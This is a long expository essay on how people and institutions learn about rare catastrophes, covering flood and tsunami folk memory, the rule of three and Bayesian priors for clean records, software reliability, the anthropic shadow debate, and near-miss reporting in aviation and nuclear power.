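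If experience can lead people to discount a description they still have in front of them, it can presumably lead them to discount a warning from their grandparents. The chance that a once-in-a-century flood does not occur in 25 years is $0.99^{25}$, or 78%, and for 50 years it is 61%. Most people who founded a village would therefore have seen no great flood as adults. Choosing between buttons for a few cents is very different from choosing where to live, but in both cases a small sample usually leaves out the event that matters most.

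### One flood out of sixteen

Some disasters do stay in public memory, but others from the same years can be forgotten. Only the Magdalena Flood of July 1342 survived in public memory, and historians long thought it was central Europe's one extreme flood of the early 1340s. In *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343*, Kiss, Viglione and colleagues (2026) went through more than a thousand source entries and found 16 major floods between late 1341 and 1343. They estimate that four of these were of a size expected only once in 500 to 1,000 years.

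One possible reason is that people in the German lands put up numerous flood marks and plaques on well-known buildings after it, which they had not done before. Nobody set a flood mark in Prague for the Candlemas Flood of February 1342, although it swept away most of a stone bridge that had stood since 1172. Kiss and colleagues also say that chroniclers may have built up one emblematic catastrophe, and that people may have seen the later floods as more of the same. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the marks from the other possible causes.

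Some of the changes people made after the 1342 flood benefited later generations even if they knew nothing about it. When the people of Prague replaced the lost bridge, they gave the new one, now called the Charles Bridge, higher and broader arches and pointed piers to break up ice. They also raised the riverbanks by up to nine metres.

### The tsunami story of Simeulue

An evacuation works only if people know when to run, whereas a bridge can stand for centuries without anyone thinking about floods. People on Simeulue, an Indonesian island off Sumatra, still knew when to run in 2004, almost 98 years after a tsunami devastated the island in January 1907. According to the geologist Lori Dengler's *Remembering the Indian Ocean tsunami twenty years later* (2024), an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck close to the island's coast on 26 December 2004, and the first surge arrived eight minutes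 after the shaking began. In the village of Langi, waves of about 14 metres destroyed the houses, but everyone survived.

Seven of Simeulue's nearly 80,000 people died. According to the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, islanders insist that six of the seven died in the earthquake rather than the waves. *How an oral history saved thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) records that the waves destroyed entire villages even in the south, where they averaged three metres, so gentler waves do not explain the low toll. In most of the places that Dengler's team studied on the Sumatran coast, at least 80% of the population had died.

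Sutton, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining a Transformative Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*, interviewed 58 islanders about how they had known what to do. Nearly all told the same short story about the *smong*, the local word for a tsunami: if there is a big earthquake and the sea draws back, run to the hills at once. They had heard it as children, in bedtime stories, lullabies and mournful wedding songs. Sixty per cent named a grandmother as a source. Families added the names of relatives who had died in 1907. One man's grandmother told the story every Thursday evening, until he was bored with it.

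Sutton and colleagues think the story lasted because children heard it early, often and always in the same form, from someone they loved and trusted. This is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but they all took place after the story had worked. The researchers had no comparison island where grandmothers told the same story but people stayed on the beach.

Dengler's account suggests another reason. Long earthquakes sent the islanders into the hills every two or three years, and they stayed there for days. When Dengler asked people in Langi why they bothered, since a tsunami hardly ever followed, they answered that every earthquake was a chance to practise. So although 97 years passed without a tsunami, the islanders kept getting the signal to run. The precaution was also fairly easy. Spending a few days on a hill every few years is less of a burden than living far from water, which a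 Czech village might have to do to avoid floods.

A story can also span ninety-seven years with a single retelling. A woman who was a girl during the 1907 tsunami could have told her grandchildren about it in the 1960s or 1970s, and they were adults in 2004. Simeulue therefore shows that people can pass down a lesson for longer than the two generations of the Czech villages, but not that they can pass one down for many centuries.

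On the nearby mainland, the gap between destructive tsunamis was about six centuries. Daly, Sieh and colleagues (2019), in *Archaeological evidence that a late 14th-century tsunami devastated the coast*, found that a tsunami had destroyed settlements on the same stretch of northern Sumatra that the 2004 wave devastated. People in Banda Aceh, the main city there, had their own word for a tsunami, *ie beuna*, but no widely shared advice about what to do if one came. When visitors from Simeulue shouted warnings there in 2004, people mocked them. Simeulue also had a word, *smong*, before 1907, but apparently no lesson about how to respond. In both places, the word seems to have survived longer than any knowledge of how to escape the danger.

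### How useless precautions survive

A practice can also last for generations without ever having worked. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, showed mathematically how a useless remedy can spread faster than a good one. In their simplest case, a person falls ill once and uses a remedy where others can see it. Some of those people copy it, without being able to judge whether it works. The patient stops displaying the remedy on recovering, giving up on it or dying. The average number of new users that one patient produces is then

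$$\frac{b}{r+e+a+d}$$

where $b$ is the rate at which observers copy the patient, $r$ is the natural rate of recovery, $e$ is the extra recovery due to the remedy, $a$ is the rate at which patients give up on it and $d$ is the death rate.

Suppose a patient wins 12 converts per year of illness, the illness lasts two months without treatment ($r=6$ per year), and deaths are rare enough to ignore. A useless remedy has $e=0$. If patients take six months on average to lose faith in it ($a=2$), each produces $12/8=1.5$ new users, and the remedy spreads. A remedy that halves the length of the illness has $e=6$. Even if patients rarely give it up ($a=0.5$), each produces only $12/12.5=0.96$ new users, and the remedy dies out. Patients who use the useless remedy stay ill longer, so more people see them using it.

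The result depends on how quickly people give up. If they dropped the useless remedy after a month ($a=12$), each patient would produce only 0.67 new users. Remedies that work also have an advantage when people keep displaying them after recovery, and when the illness recurs, because satisfied patients display the remedy again at each bout. Preventive treatments do worse than cures in the model because people who stay well have fewer occasions to display them.

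Tanaka and colleagues built this model for illness, and it is not a survey of real medicine. When a disaster has not yet happened, people give up precautions mostly because of their cost, so a cheap, useless precaution may outlast an expensive one that would have worked.

When failures do occur, people may not hear about them. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) modelled why so many societies have relied on divination. They found that people can overrate it if they start with a strong belief in it, if its failures are under-reported, and if they assume that everyone who uses it believes in it. Suppose a diviner predicts the sex of 100 babies and gets 50 right by luck. If families talk about every correct prediction but only one in five of the wrong ones, listeners hear of 50 successes and 10 failures, so the diviner appears to be right 83% of the time.

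Hong (2025), in *When Rituals Fail*, asked why repeated failures don't eventually destroy people's confidence in a ritual. People usually find an excuse for each failure. The Azande of central Africa, for example, blamed an oracle's mistakes on the wrong variety of poison, a broken taboo or witchcraft. Hong argues that each failure still lowers a person's confidence a little. But people keep their doubts to themselves and assume that neighbours who conform also believe. Many traditional societies also have no records of the failures. Better records would help, at least where failures occur.

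People may keep using a bad method that looks right even when they get prompt feedback. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, had 480 people feed nutrients to nine plants on a screen. Participants saw a score after every attempt and passed advice to the next participants, over four generations. The best method was to give every plant one dose of the cheapest nutrient, blue. Scores improved from one generation to the next when all the plants were grey, but showed no clear improvement when the plants were coloured. Many participants then matched the nutrients to the flower colours, which cost about five times as much as the best method, and tried fewer alternatives.

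### Markers, rituals, drills and laws

A flood mark records how high the water came. This is valuable because people along the Vltava did not know exactly where the flood zone ended. But people who read the mark must still decide what to do about it, and they may do nothing. Sutton and colleagues note that people in some parts of Japan ignored historic tsunami markers.

Stories and rituals can preserve a practice if they contain a plain instruction. *Disaster risk, disaster resilience and traditional cultures as collective memory* describes those of Central Sulawesi, another Indonesian region with earthquakes and tsunamis, which often take the form of legends. In one, a hero's dog fights a giant eel so fiercely that the ground seems to quake. A child could remember that story without learning to leave the beach. The story on Simeulue was less dramatic but more useful because it told people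 what to do. Even there, residents were working to keep it alive two decades after the tsunami, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Some People on Indonesia’s Simeulue Island Relied on Folklore* (2024).

Drills do more, because they give people feedback on part of the practice. Running to the hills every few years shows the villagers whether the path is clear and who needs a cart, but not whether the hill is high enough. Regular drills will also preserve a wrong response just as well as a right one, much as the manioc cooks passed on a routine whose value they could not check.

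Law works differently, by frequently penalizing people who neglect a danger they almost never meet. Since experience teaches people to discount rare events, Erev and Marx expect frequent mild penalties to work better than rare harsh ones. In one study they describe, exam supervisors delayed drawing up the seating plan that could have served as evidence for severe punishment. Instead, they moved any student who seemed to be looking around to the front row, and cheating fell. Yearly building inspections could help enforce a flood rule in the same way. Unlike a story, such a rule can begin without a generation of frightened witnesses, which makes law the most promising support for a precaution against something that has never happened.

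But inspectors can enforce only the rule as written, and a rule can outlast the reasons for it, like any other practice. Official protection may also weaken people's own habits. On Nias, an island south of Simeulue, 30% of survey respondents said they would wait for a government order before evacuating. *Knowledge, attitude, and practices of tsunami-prone communities, Nias, Indonesia* attributes this to reliance on the warning system and warns that it delays escape. Where the first wave can arrive in eight minutes, people who wait for an order may not have time to escape.

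## What can a record without catastrophe tell us?

Someone who has lived beside a river for fifty years without seeing a great flood has some evidence that great floods are rare. The strength of that evidence is easy to estimate statistically if the danger is the same every year, but much harder if the danger changes.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it never happens is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean record would be a surprise, so we can look for the value of $p$ at which the chance of a clean record falls to one in twenty:

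$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3 .$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, statisticians treat $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on the risk of an event that has not occurred in $n$ trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a risk of 3%.

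Nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as one trial, the upper bound on the risk is $3/81$, or about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within the next 25 years would be about 60%. The true risk could be far lower. With a risk of 1% a year, 81 years without nuclear war would occur 44% of the time, and with a risk of 0.1% they would occur 92% of the time. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, although the two risks differ tenfold.

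Counting days instead of years doesn't add evidence. There have been about 29,600 days, so the bound is about one in 10,000 per day, which again comes to 3.7% a year. Adding up bounds for different catastrophes is also a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds compounds their pessimism. If none of ten kinds of catastrophe has happened in 81 years, their separate bounds add up to 37% a year. But the ten taken together have also had no events in 81 years, so the bound on any of them happening is still 3.7% a year.

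### When the years are not alike

The rule assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is implausible for nuclear war. If the risk in year $i$ is $p_i$, the chance of a record without catastrophe is the product of $(1-p_i)$ over all years, and very different histories can give similar products.

Suppose the risk was 0.1% in each of the first 80 years and 50% in the last. The chance of a clean record would be $0.999^{80}\times0.5$, or 46%, so we would have no good reason to reject this history, even though the latest risk is more than 13 times the 3.7% bound. Or suppose most of the danger came in five years of crisis, with a risk of 20% in each, and the other 76 years each had a risk of 0.1%. A clean record would then occur 30% of the time, and today's risk would be far below the bound. The rule limits only the average risk over the whole period. Anyone who applies it to next year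 needs a separate reason to think that next year will resemble the past.

The years may also depend on one another. If the same fear of retaliation kept the peace in all of them, they are partly repeats of a single observation. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that in software testing even small departures from independence can change the conclusion significantly.

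Experience under old conditions is still useful under new ones, but only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless vehicle that moves to a setting where adverse situations are somewhat rarer. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the vehicle is safe enough. After 200 clean trials in the new setting, confidence rises to 84.4%. Another 1,000 clean trials from the old setting would raise it to 89.9%, but further trials there would add less and less, because they can't remove the doubt about how closely the two settings resemble each other.

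### The answer depends on prior belief

A 95% bound means that a higher risk would have produced a clean record at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the risk is below the bound. Calculating a probability for the risk itself requires Bayes' theorem, which combines the record with a "prior", a description of what the observer believed beforehand.

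Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used a family of priors with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Holding such a prior is roughly like having already seen $a$ failures in a period of length $b$. After a further period $t_0$ without failure, the expected failure rate is $a/(b+t_0)$, and the chance of another period $t$ without failure is

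$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

Here is what four observers would conclude from 81 years without nuclear war:

| Prior | $a$ | $b$ (years) | Expected wars per year, before | Expected wars per year, after | Chance of war in the next 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 1 | 0 | undefined | 1.2% | 50% |
| Low rates somewhat likelier | ½ | 0 | undefined | 0.6% | 29% |
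| Optimist | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 7% |
| Pessimist | 4 | 40 | 10% | 3.3% | 87% |

The first two priors are both common ways to represent ignorance, yet one gives almost twice the risk of the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes "noninformative" priors in general for the same reason, and recommends putting all available information into the prior instead. The record lowers the pessimist's estimate of the risk considerably, but not enough to make peace likely. It barely changes the optimist's estimate, because 81 years is short compared with the thousand the optimist expected to wait.

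With the first prior, the formula becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so an observer who starts from this kind of ignorance should give even odds that a clean record will continue for as long as it has already lasted.

### A billion hours without failure

Littlewood and Strigini asked how anyone could show that safety-critical software is reliable enough. American rules for airliners required less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The rules formally excluded software faults from this figure, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no good reason to exempt software from such targets. They also did not consider the target extravagant. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

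By the even-odds rule, an observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to give the software an even chance of lasting another billion. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 114 years. Reaching 95% confidence under the rule of three would take three times as much testing.

Strong prior belief can shorten the test, but then most of the final confidence comes from the belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the software must have even odds of running for a million hours without failing, and the testers can run it for only a thousand. They find that an observer who ends up with even odds must have started at around 46%, so the testing added only about four percentage points.

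Grounds other than testing for such a strong belief also have limits. Fixing faults as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are fixed first. In one command-and-control system, engineers raised the average time to the next failure 3.7-fold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. If a method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the eleventh succeeds is $11/12$, or 92%, far below the confidence required. Separate teams can write several versions of a program so that one works when another fails, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

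Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a team could build software this reliable and not know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. They recommended relying less on any one component. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. This limit encouraged designers to use separate backup systems.

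In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), the same two researchers noted that faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible. But a tester who runs a huge number of simulated hours must also ask whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. The researchers also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

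### Assuming the worst prior that fits the evidence

Later researchers have tried to make prior beliefs easier to defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor needs to state only part of a prior, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". The assessor then draws the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with this statement would give.

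The extra testing that this caution requires shows how much an ordinary prior can assume. Salako and Muhammad considered an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that some software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad then kept only three facts about that prior: how much belief it puts on failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the worst prior that fits those facts, the assessor needs 46,861 demands without failure. The original prior required about a tenth as many because of its exact shape, which nobody had justified.

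Good prior evidence can still greatly reduce the testing needed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, discuss how to show that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, who is involved in about one per 100 million miles. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor whose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than the target needs only 69 million.

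A developer can also build confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new airliner. Flight tests need to justify only the first six months of flying with a small fleet. If those months go well, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a fleet can grow this way without exceeding a chosen level of risk.

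This is a sensible way to introduce aircraft and cars, where an early accident destroys only one vehicle. It helps much less when a failure would be unrecoverable. If the first stage is large enough to cause the catastrophe, everyone is exposed before there is any record. If it is too small to cause one, its clean record is evidence about a smaller system, and someone still has to argue that the larger one will behave the same way.

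### Could survival itself distort the record?

A clean record might also mislead because people can't find a catastrophe in their past if it would have prevented them from existing. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this makes us underestimate the risk of events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, with probability $P$ of occurring in some past period. If it occurs, humanity survives with probability $Q$. The probability that survivors find the catastrophe in their past is

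$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and kills everyone 99% of the time it occurs ($Q=0.01$), then out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 escape it. The other 500 suffer it, and only five of those still have inhabitants. Of the 505 inhabited planets, five, or about 1%, have the event in their past. Survivors who took this frequency as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 50. Ćirković and colleagues used a 10% chance of survival in their example, which gives a factor of 5.5.

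The factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. They concluded that history gives us no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They therefore rejected a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived billions of years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts that survivors will usually find few catastrophes in their past, but denies that they should therefore raise their estimates of the risk. He argues that humanity's survival is itself evidence of a low risk, because worlds with frequent catastrophes rarely have survivors.

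We can see both effects by comparing a dangerous world, where the event has a 50% chance of occurring in each period, with a safer one, where the chance is 1%. In both worlds, the event has a 99% chance of killing everyone if it occurs.

| In one period | Dangerous world | Safer world |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 50.5% | 99.01% |
| Survivors find no event in that period | 99.0% | 99.99% |
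| Humanity survives and there was no event | 50% | 99% |

A clean record is strong evidence for the safer world if survival also counts as evidence. After ten clean periods, the evidence in the third row, which includes survival, favours the safer world by more than 900 to 1. Ten tails in a row would give the same ratio for a coin that lands heads either 50% or 1% of the time. The second row leaves survival out and gives a ratio of just 1.1 to 1, because survivors nearly always have a clean record. Read alone, it makes such a record look almost worthless.

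Thomas shows that the cancellation is exact even when survivors do find some catastrophes. The chance that humanity lives through $n$ periods with $k$ eruptions is

$$\binom{n}{k}P^k(1-P)^{n-k}Q^k .$$

The factor $Q^k$ does not depend on $P$, so it cancels when we compare values of $P$. This leaves the formula for $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin. With a long enough record, the best estimate of the eruption rate is close to the observed frequency, however deadly eruptions are. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point by replacing survival with the colour of the sky, which nobody's existence depends on. Once observers know the historical record, the colour gives them no further information about the risk.

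### Whose survival counts as evidence?

Defenders of the shadow can reply that our survival shouldn't count as evidence, because we could not have observed our own extinction. Thomas answers by imagining Jill, a historian on Mars who studies Earth and whose own planet is in no danger. Jill could have found everyone on Earth dead, so when she finds people alive, she clearly has evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about both planets and differs only in knowing that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should change Jack's view of volcanoes.

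How the evidence was gathered does matter. Thomas contrasts two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns almost nothing from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. A researcher who picks ten young people at random, and later finds that all ten have reached 100, learns a lot. In Thomas's example, Jill watches one particular planet, so she is more like the second researcher. She would be like the first if she had searched a thousand planets for one with living inhabitants.

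The least settled part of the argument concerns beliefs about one's own place in the world. Thomas assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers doubt this, and Thomas expects the assumption to remain controversial. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) still accepts the anthropic shadow and infers that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue and that surprisingly small human actions could set it off.

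Thomas's argument about the toy model seems stronger. Ćirković and colleagues correctly calculate how often survivors will find a catastrophe in their past, but their calculation assumes survival from the start and so leaves out the strongest evidence, which is survival itself. For nuclear war, the dispute matters only if the war would leave few or no survivors. If 90% of such wars left any survivors, the anthropic shadow would change the estimate by only about a tenth. For a war that killed everyone, Ćirković and colleagues' view implies that 81 years without one are no evidence about the risk, while on Thomas's view the 3.7% bound still applies, along with its assumption that the years are alike.

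Researchers can sometimes avoid the dispute by using evidence from elsewhere. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross the Earth's path, and that count does not depend on which impacts our ancestors survived.

### Old dangers and new ones

A clean record is most useful when it is long and the danger has not changed. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. By the rule of three, the average risk of extinction from natural causes over that time was probably below 0.15% a century. Thomas, who defends this kind of inference, notes that surviving this long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000.

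None of those 200,000 years is a trial of a technology invented last decade. After five years without a catastrophe, the exact form of the rule gives an upper bound of 45% on the yearly risk. If engineers make the technology more powerful every year, even those five years are not trials of the same thing. A developer who claims the yearly risk is one in a million is therefore relying almost entirely on other evidence, such as an understanding of how the technology works or a count of its near failures.

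## How can near misses and small accidents stand in for a catastrophe?

An airline may go for decades without a fatal crash, but its managers still have to learn how to prevent one. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations learn when they have so few examples. They found that people study single events in more detail, treat near misses as "near-histories" that show what could have happened, and simulate hypothetical events.

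### Learning more from one event

An accident counts as one data point in a crash rate, but investigators may find many things in it to fix. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) describes a 1997 Southwest Airlines accident that seriously injured one passenger. Investigators listed six causes. Birds got into an engine, and the pilot wrongly abandoned the take-off. A flight attendant then ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, talking to the other attendants or finding out where the suspected fire was. The sixth cause was that the airline had not trained all its crews to work together. The accident would probably not have happened if any one of the six had been absent.

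Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira (2009), in *Experiencing the Improbable*, distinguish between viewing a rare event as a probability to estimate and viewing it as an opportunity to make sense of something unusual. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends that airlines treat single events as detailed stories, because aviation is now so safe that they have few accidents to learn from.

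March and colleagues proposed two tests for a lesson learned this way. A lesson is *reliable* if people in the organisation share it and it stays the same over time. It is *valid* if it is right about the causes, so people can use it to predict and control what happens. Organisations need both, but one doesn't guarantee the other. After the Comet crash off Elba, de Havilland and the airlines agreed on what to modify, but the next crash showed their lesson was not valid.

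Near misses are especially hard to interpret. If a pilot swerves just in time to avoid another aircraft, managers can conclude either that collisions are a real danger or that pilots know how to avoid them. More detail may not settle which conclusion is right, and the reassuring one is often more tempting. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* adds that people are unlikely to learn from a rare event if they think they have nothing to learn. March and colleagues acknowledged that none of their methods is sure to produce valid knowledge.

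### Small events are easier to count

Near misses also help with the statistics, because fatal accidents can be too rare to show that a risk has changed. Haunschild and Sullivan put fatal airline accidents at about one in three million flights. If the risk rose to one in two million, six million flights would produce three fatal accidents on average instead of two. Three accidents wouldn't show that the risk had risen, because even at the old risk there would be three or more 32% of the time.

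Now suppose there are 100 near misses for every fatal accident. The same rise in risk would increase near misses from about 200 to about 300, which would almost never happen by chance. Counting near misses works only if they rise together with fatal accidents and somebody hears about them.

### How American pilots came to report their mistakes

The American reporting system began after a fatal TWA crash in 1974. The investigation revealed that a United Airlines crew had run into the same danger six weeks earlier (Connell, 2016, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* records that the United crew had barely missed the mountain that the TWA plane later hit. United quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines.

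In 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect such reports, but it received none in the first six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union told the FAA that a different body would have to receive them. The FAA enforces the rules, so a pilot who reported a mistake to it risked a penalty. NASA, which has no power to enforce those rules, took over the collection in 1976.

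The FAA also agreed not to penalise people for many of the violations they reported. Among other conditions, a pilot must send the report within ten days and must not have been caught breaking the rules in the previous five years, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Staff remove identifying details before adding a report to the database. By 2012 the system had received a million reports without once breaking confidentiality, its director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. It has now received over two million, according to NASA.

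Confidentiality may also help pilots learn from their own mistakes. In experiments with novice pilots and an analysis of how experienced pilots responded to dangerous incidents, those accountable to superiors were less likely to think self-critically about what they could have done differently.

The reports have led to rule changes, including, according to the director, the "sterile cockpit" rule, which forbids crews to do anything inessential during take-off, landing and other critical parts of a flight. Regulators did not have to wait for each distraction to cause a crash before banning it.

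But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. The system received more than 60,000 reports a year around 2012 and about 100,000 a year by 2021, according to Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The increase could mean that flying became more dangerous, that there were more flights, or that people became more willing to report. Any voluntary register, including one for AI incidents, has the same limitation. To estimate a risk, analysts need a fuller record and a way to judge how close each event came to disaster.

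### Giving each event a probability

A *precursor* is an event that completes part of a known path to a severe accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a programme that looks for precursors to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) traces the programme to a review panel's advice in 1978 and the inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when part of a reactor core melted.

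Nuclear plant operators must report certain events by law. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 such reports in 2024. Reviewers set aside 141 as unimportant, analyzed the other 24, and found that nine were precursors. An inspection found a tenth precursor that nobody had reported this way.

The NRC has a computer model of each plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that would damage the core and how likely each failure is. After an event, analysts change the model to match what happened. If the plant lost its outside power supply, they treat that loss as certain and calculate the chance that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed for the core to be damaged. This chance is called the *conditional core damage probability*.

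Sometimes equipment is out of order but nothing happens that would require it. Analysts then calculate how much the outage increased the chance of core damage while it lasted. In general, an event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. These are four of the significant ones:

| Date | Plant | What happened | Chance of core damage |
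|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled the emergency cooling | 40% |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | A pressure-relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open | 0.1% |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Faulty instruments falsely showed enough water in a steam generator, so operators responded late | 30% |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Inspectors found cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor lid, along with other faults in the safety systems | 0.6% |

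Analysts can combine such results to estimate how often core damage will occur. If precursor $i$ has conditional probability $p_i$, and the plants have operated for a total of $T$ reactor-years, the estimated rate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_i p_i}{T}.$$

Suppose there were 40 precursors in 500 reactor-years, each with a one in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage. These probabilities sum to 0.004, so the estimated rate of core damage is $0.004/500$, or 8 in a million per reactor-year. If analysts knew only that there had been no core damage in those 500 reactor-years, the rule of three would give an upper bound of $3/500$, or 6,000 in a million. An upper bound and an estimate are not strictly comparable, but the precursors clearly add a great deal of information, most of which comes from the model used to assign their probabilities.

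### What the formula can get wrong

The formula can count the same danger twice. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years on average, its backup generator is out of order 1% of the time, and the core is damaged only if both happen at once. The true rate of core damage is $0.1\times0.01$, or one in a thousand per year. In 1,000 reactor-years, the plant will lose power about 100 times, and each loss counts as a 1% chance of core damage, for a total of 1. The generator will also be out of order for a total of about ten years, and each of those years counts as a 10% chance of core damage, which adds another 1. Unless analysts correct for the overlap, dividing the sum of 2 by 1,000 years gives twice the true rate.

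A few events can also dominate the sum. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, which a simple count would not show. One more or one fewer event of that size would change the estimate considerably.

A more serious problem for an unprecedented disaster is that the probabilities come from models, which cover only the paths to disaster that somebody has thought of. If an event brings a plant closer to an accident by an unknown path, the model will give it a low probability or none. Modellers can also misjudge a path they have thought of. De Havilland's engineers tested the Comet's cabin for fatigue and wrongly concluded that it was safe, so a model they built would probably have given a very low probability to a break-up that began at a window corner.

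The models may leave out even known dangers. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in December 2017. Until then, its analyses generally left out earthquakes, fires and floods unless one of them had caused the event or the fault was in the protection against them. The programme feeds what analysts learn back into the models, which makes later estimates better, but someone first has to notice that an event does not fit the model.

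The 1977 event at Davis-Besse shows another limitation of these scores. Eighteen months after a valve stuck open there, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The NRC's scoring programme, which did not yet exist in 1977, later gave the Davis-Besse event only a 0.1% probability of core damage, far lower than for the Browns Ferry fire. That figure may have been right, but it covers only the risk at Davis-Besse that day, not how likely the same fault was to recur at other plants or how well their operators would handle it. An engineer could have learned more by asking where else the valve might stick than by looking only at the score.

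### Do accident rates respond to experience?

If these methods work, organisations should have fewer accidents after learning from earlier events. Haunschild and Sullivan tested this with 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An accident involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage, and an incident was any other event that affected or could have affected safety. The average rate was about four events per 100,000 departures.

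Airlines that had experienced more events in the previous three years had somewhat lower rates afterwards, after allowing for their size, age and profits. But the variety of causes mattered more. The researchers sorted causes into 23 types and measured variety as

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{23}P_i\ln P_i ,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of causes that belong to type $i$. If all the causes are of one type, $H$ is zero. If four types are equally common, it is about 1.39.

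They then compared airlines that differed by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data:

| One standard deviation more of | Later accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|
| Recent accidents and incidents | 0.2 fewer |
| Variety of causes within each event | 0.9 fewer |
| Variety of causes across all events | 1.7 fewer |

One executive's story suggests why it might help for accidents to vary. A pilot at one airline took off without having the aircraft de-iced, and crashed. Within a year, a maintenance crew there forgot to put some engine covers back on, and both engines lost their oil in flight. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might have blamed the pilots. Because the accidents looked so different, managers looked for what they had in common, and found that staff were under pressure to depart on time.

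The results have some weaknesses. Airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones (correlation 0.82), so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate. The benefit of variety did not appear among the largest airlines, which seemed to learn from the experience of the whole industry instead. In about a third of the yearly records, the airline had had no events in the previous three years, so there was no variety to measure, even though these airlines are the most like a society facing a disaster that has never happened.

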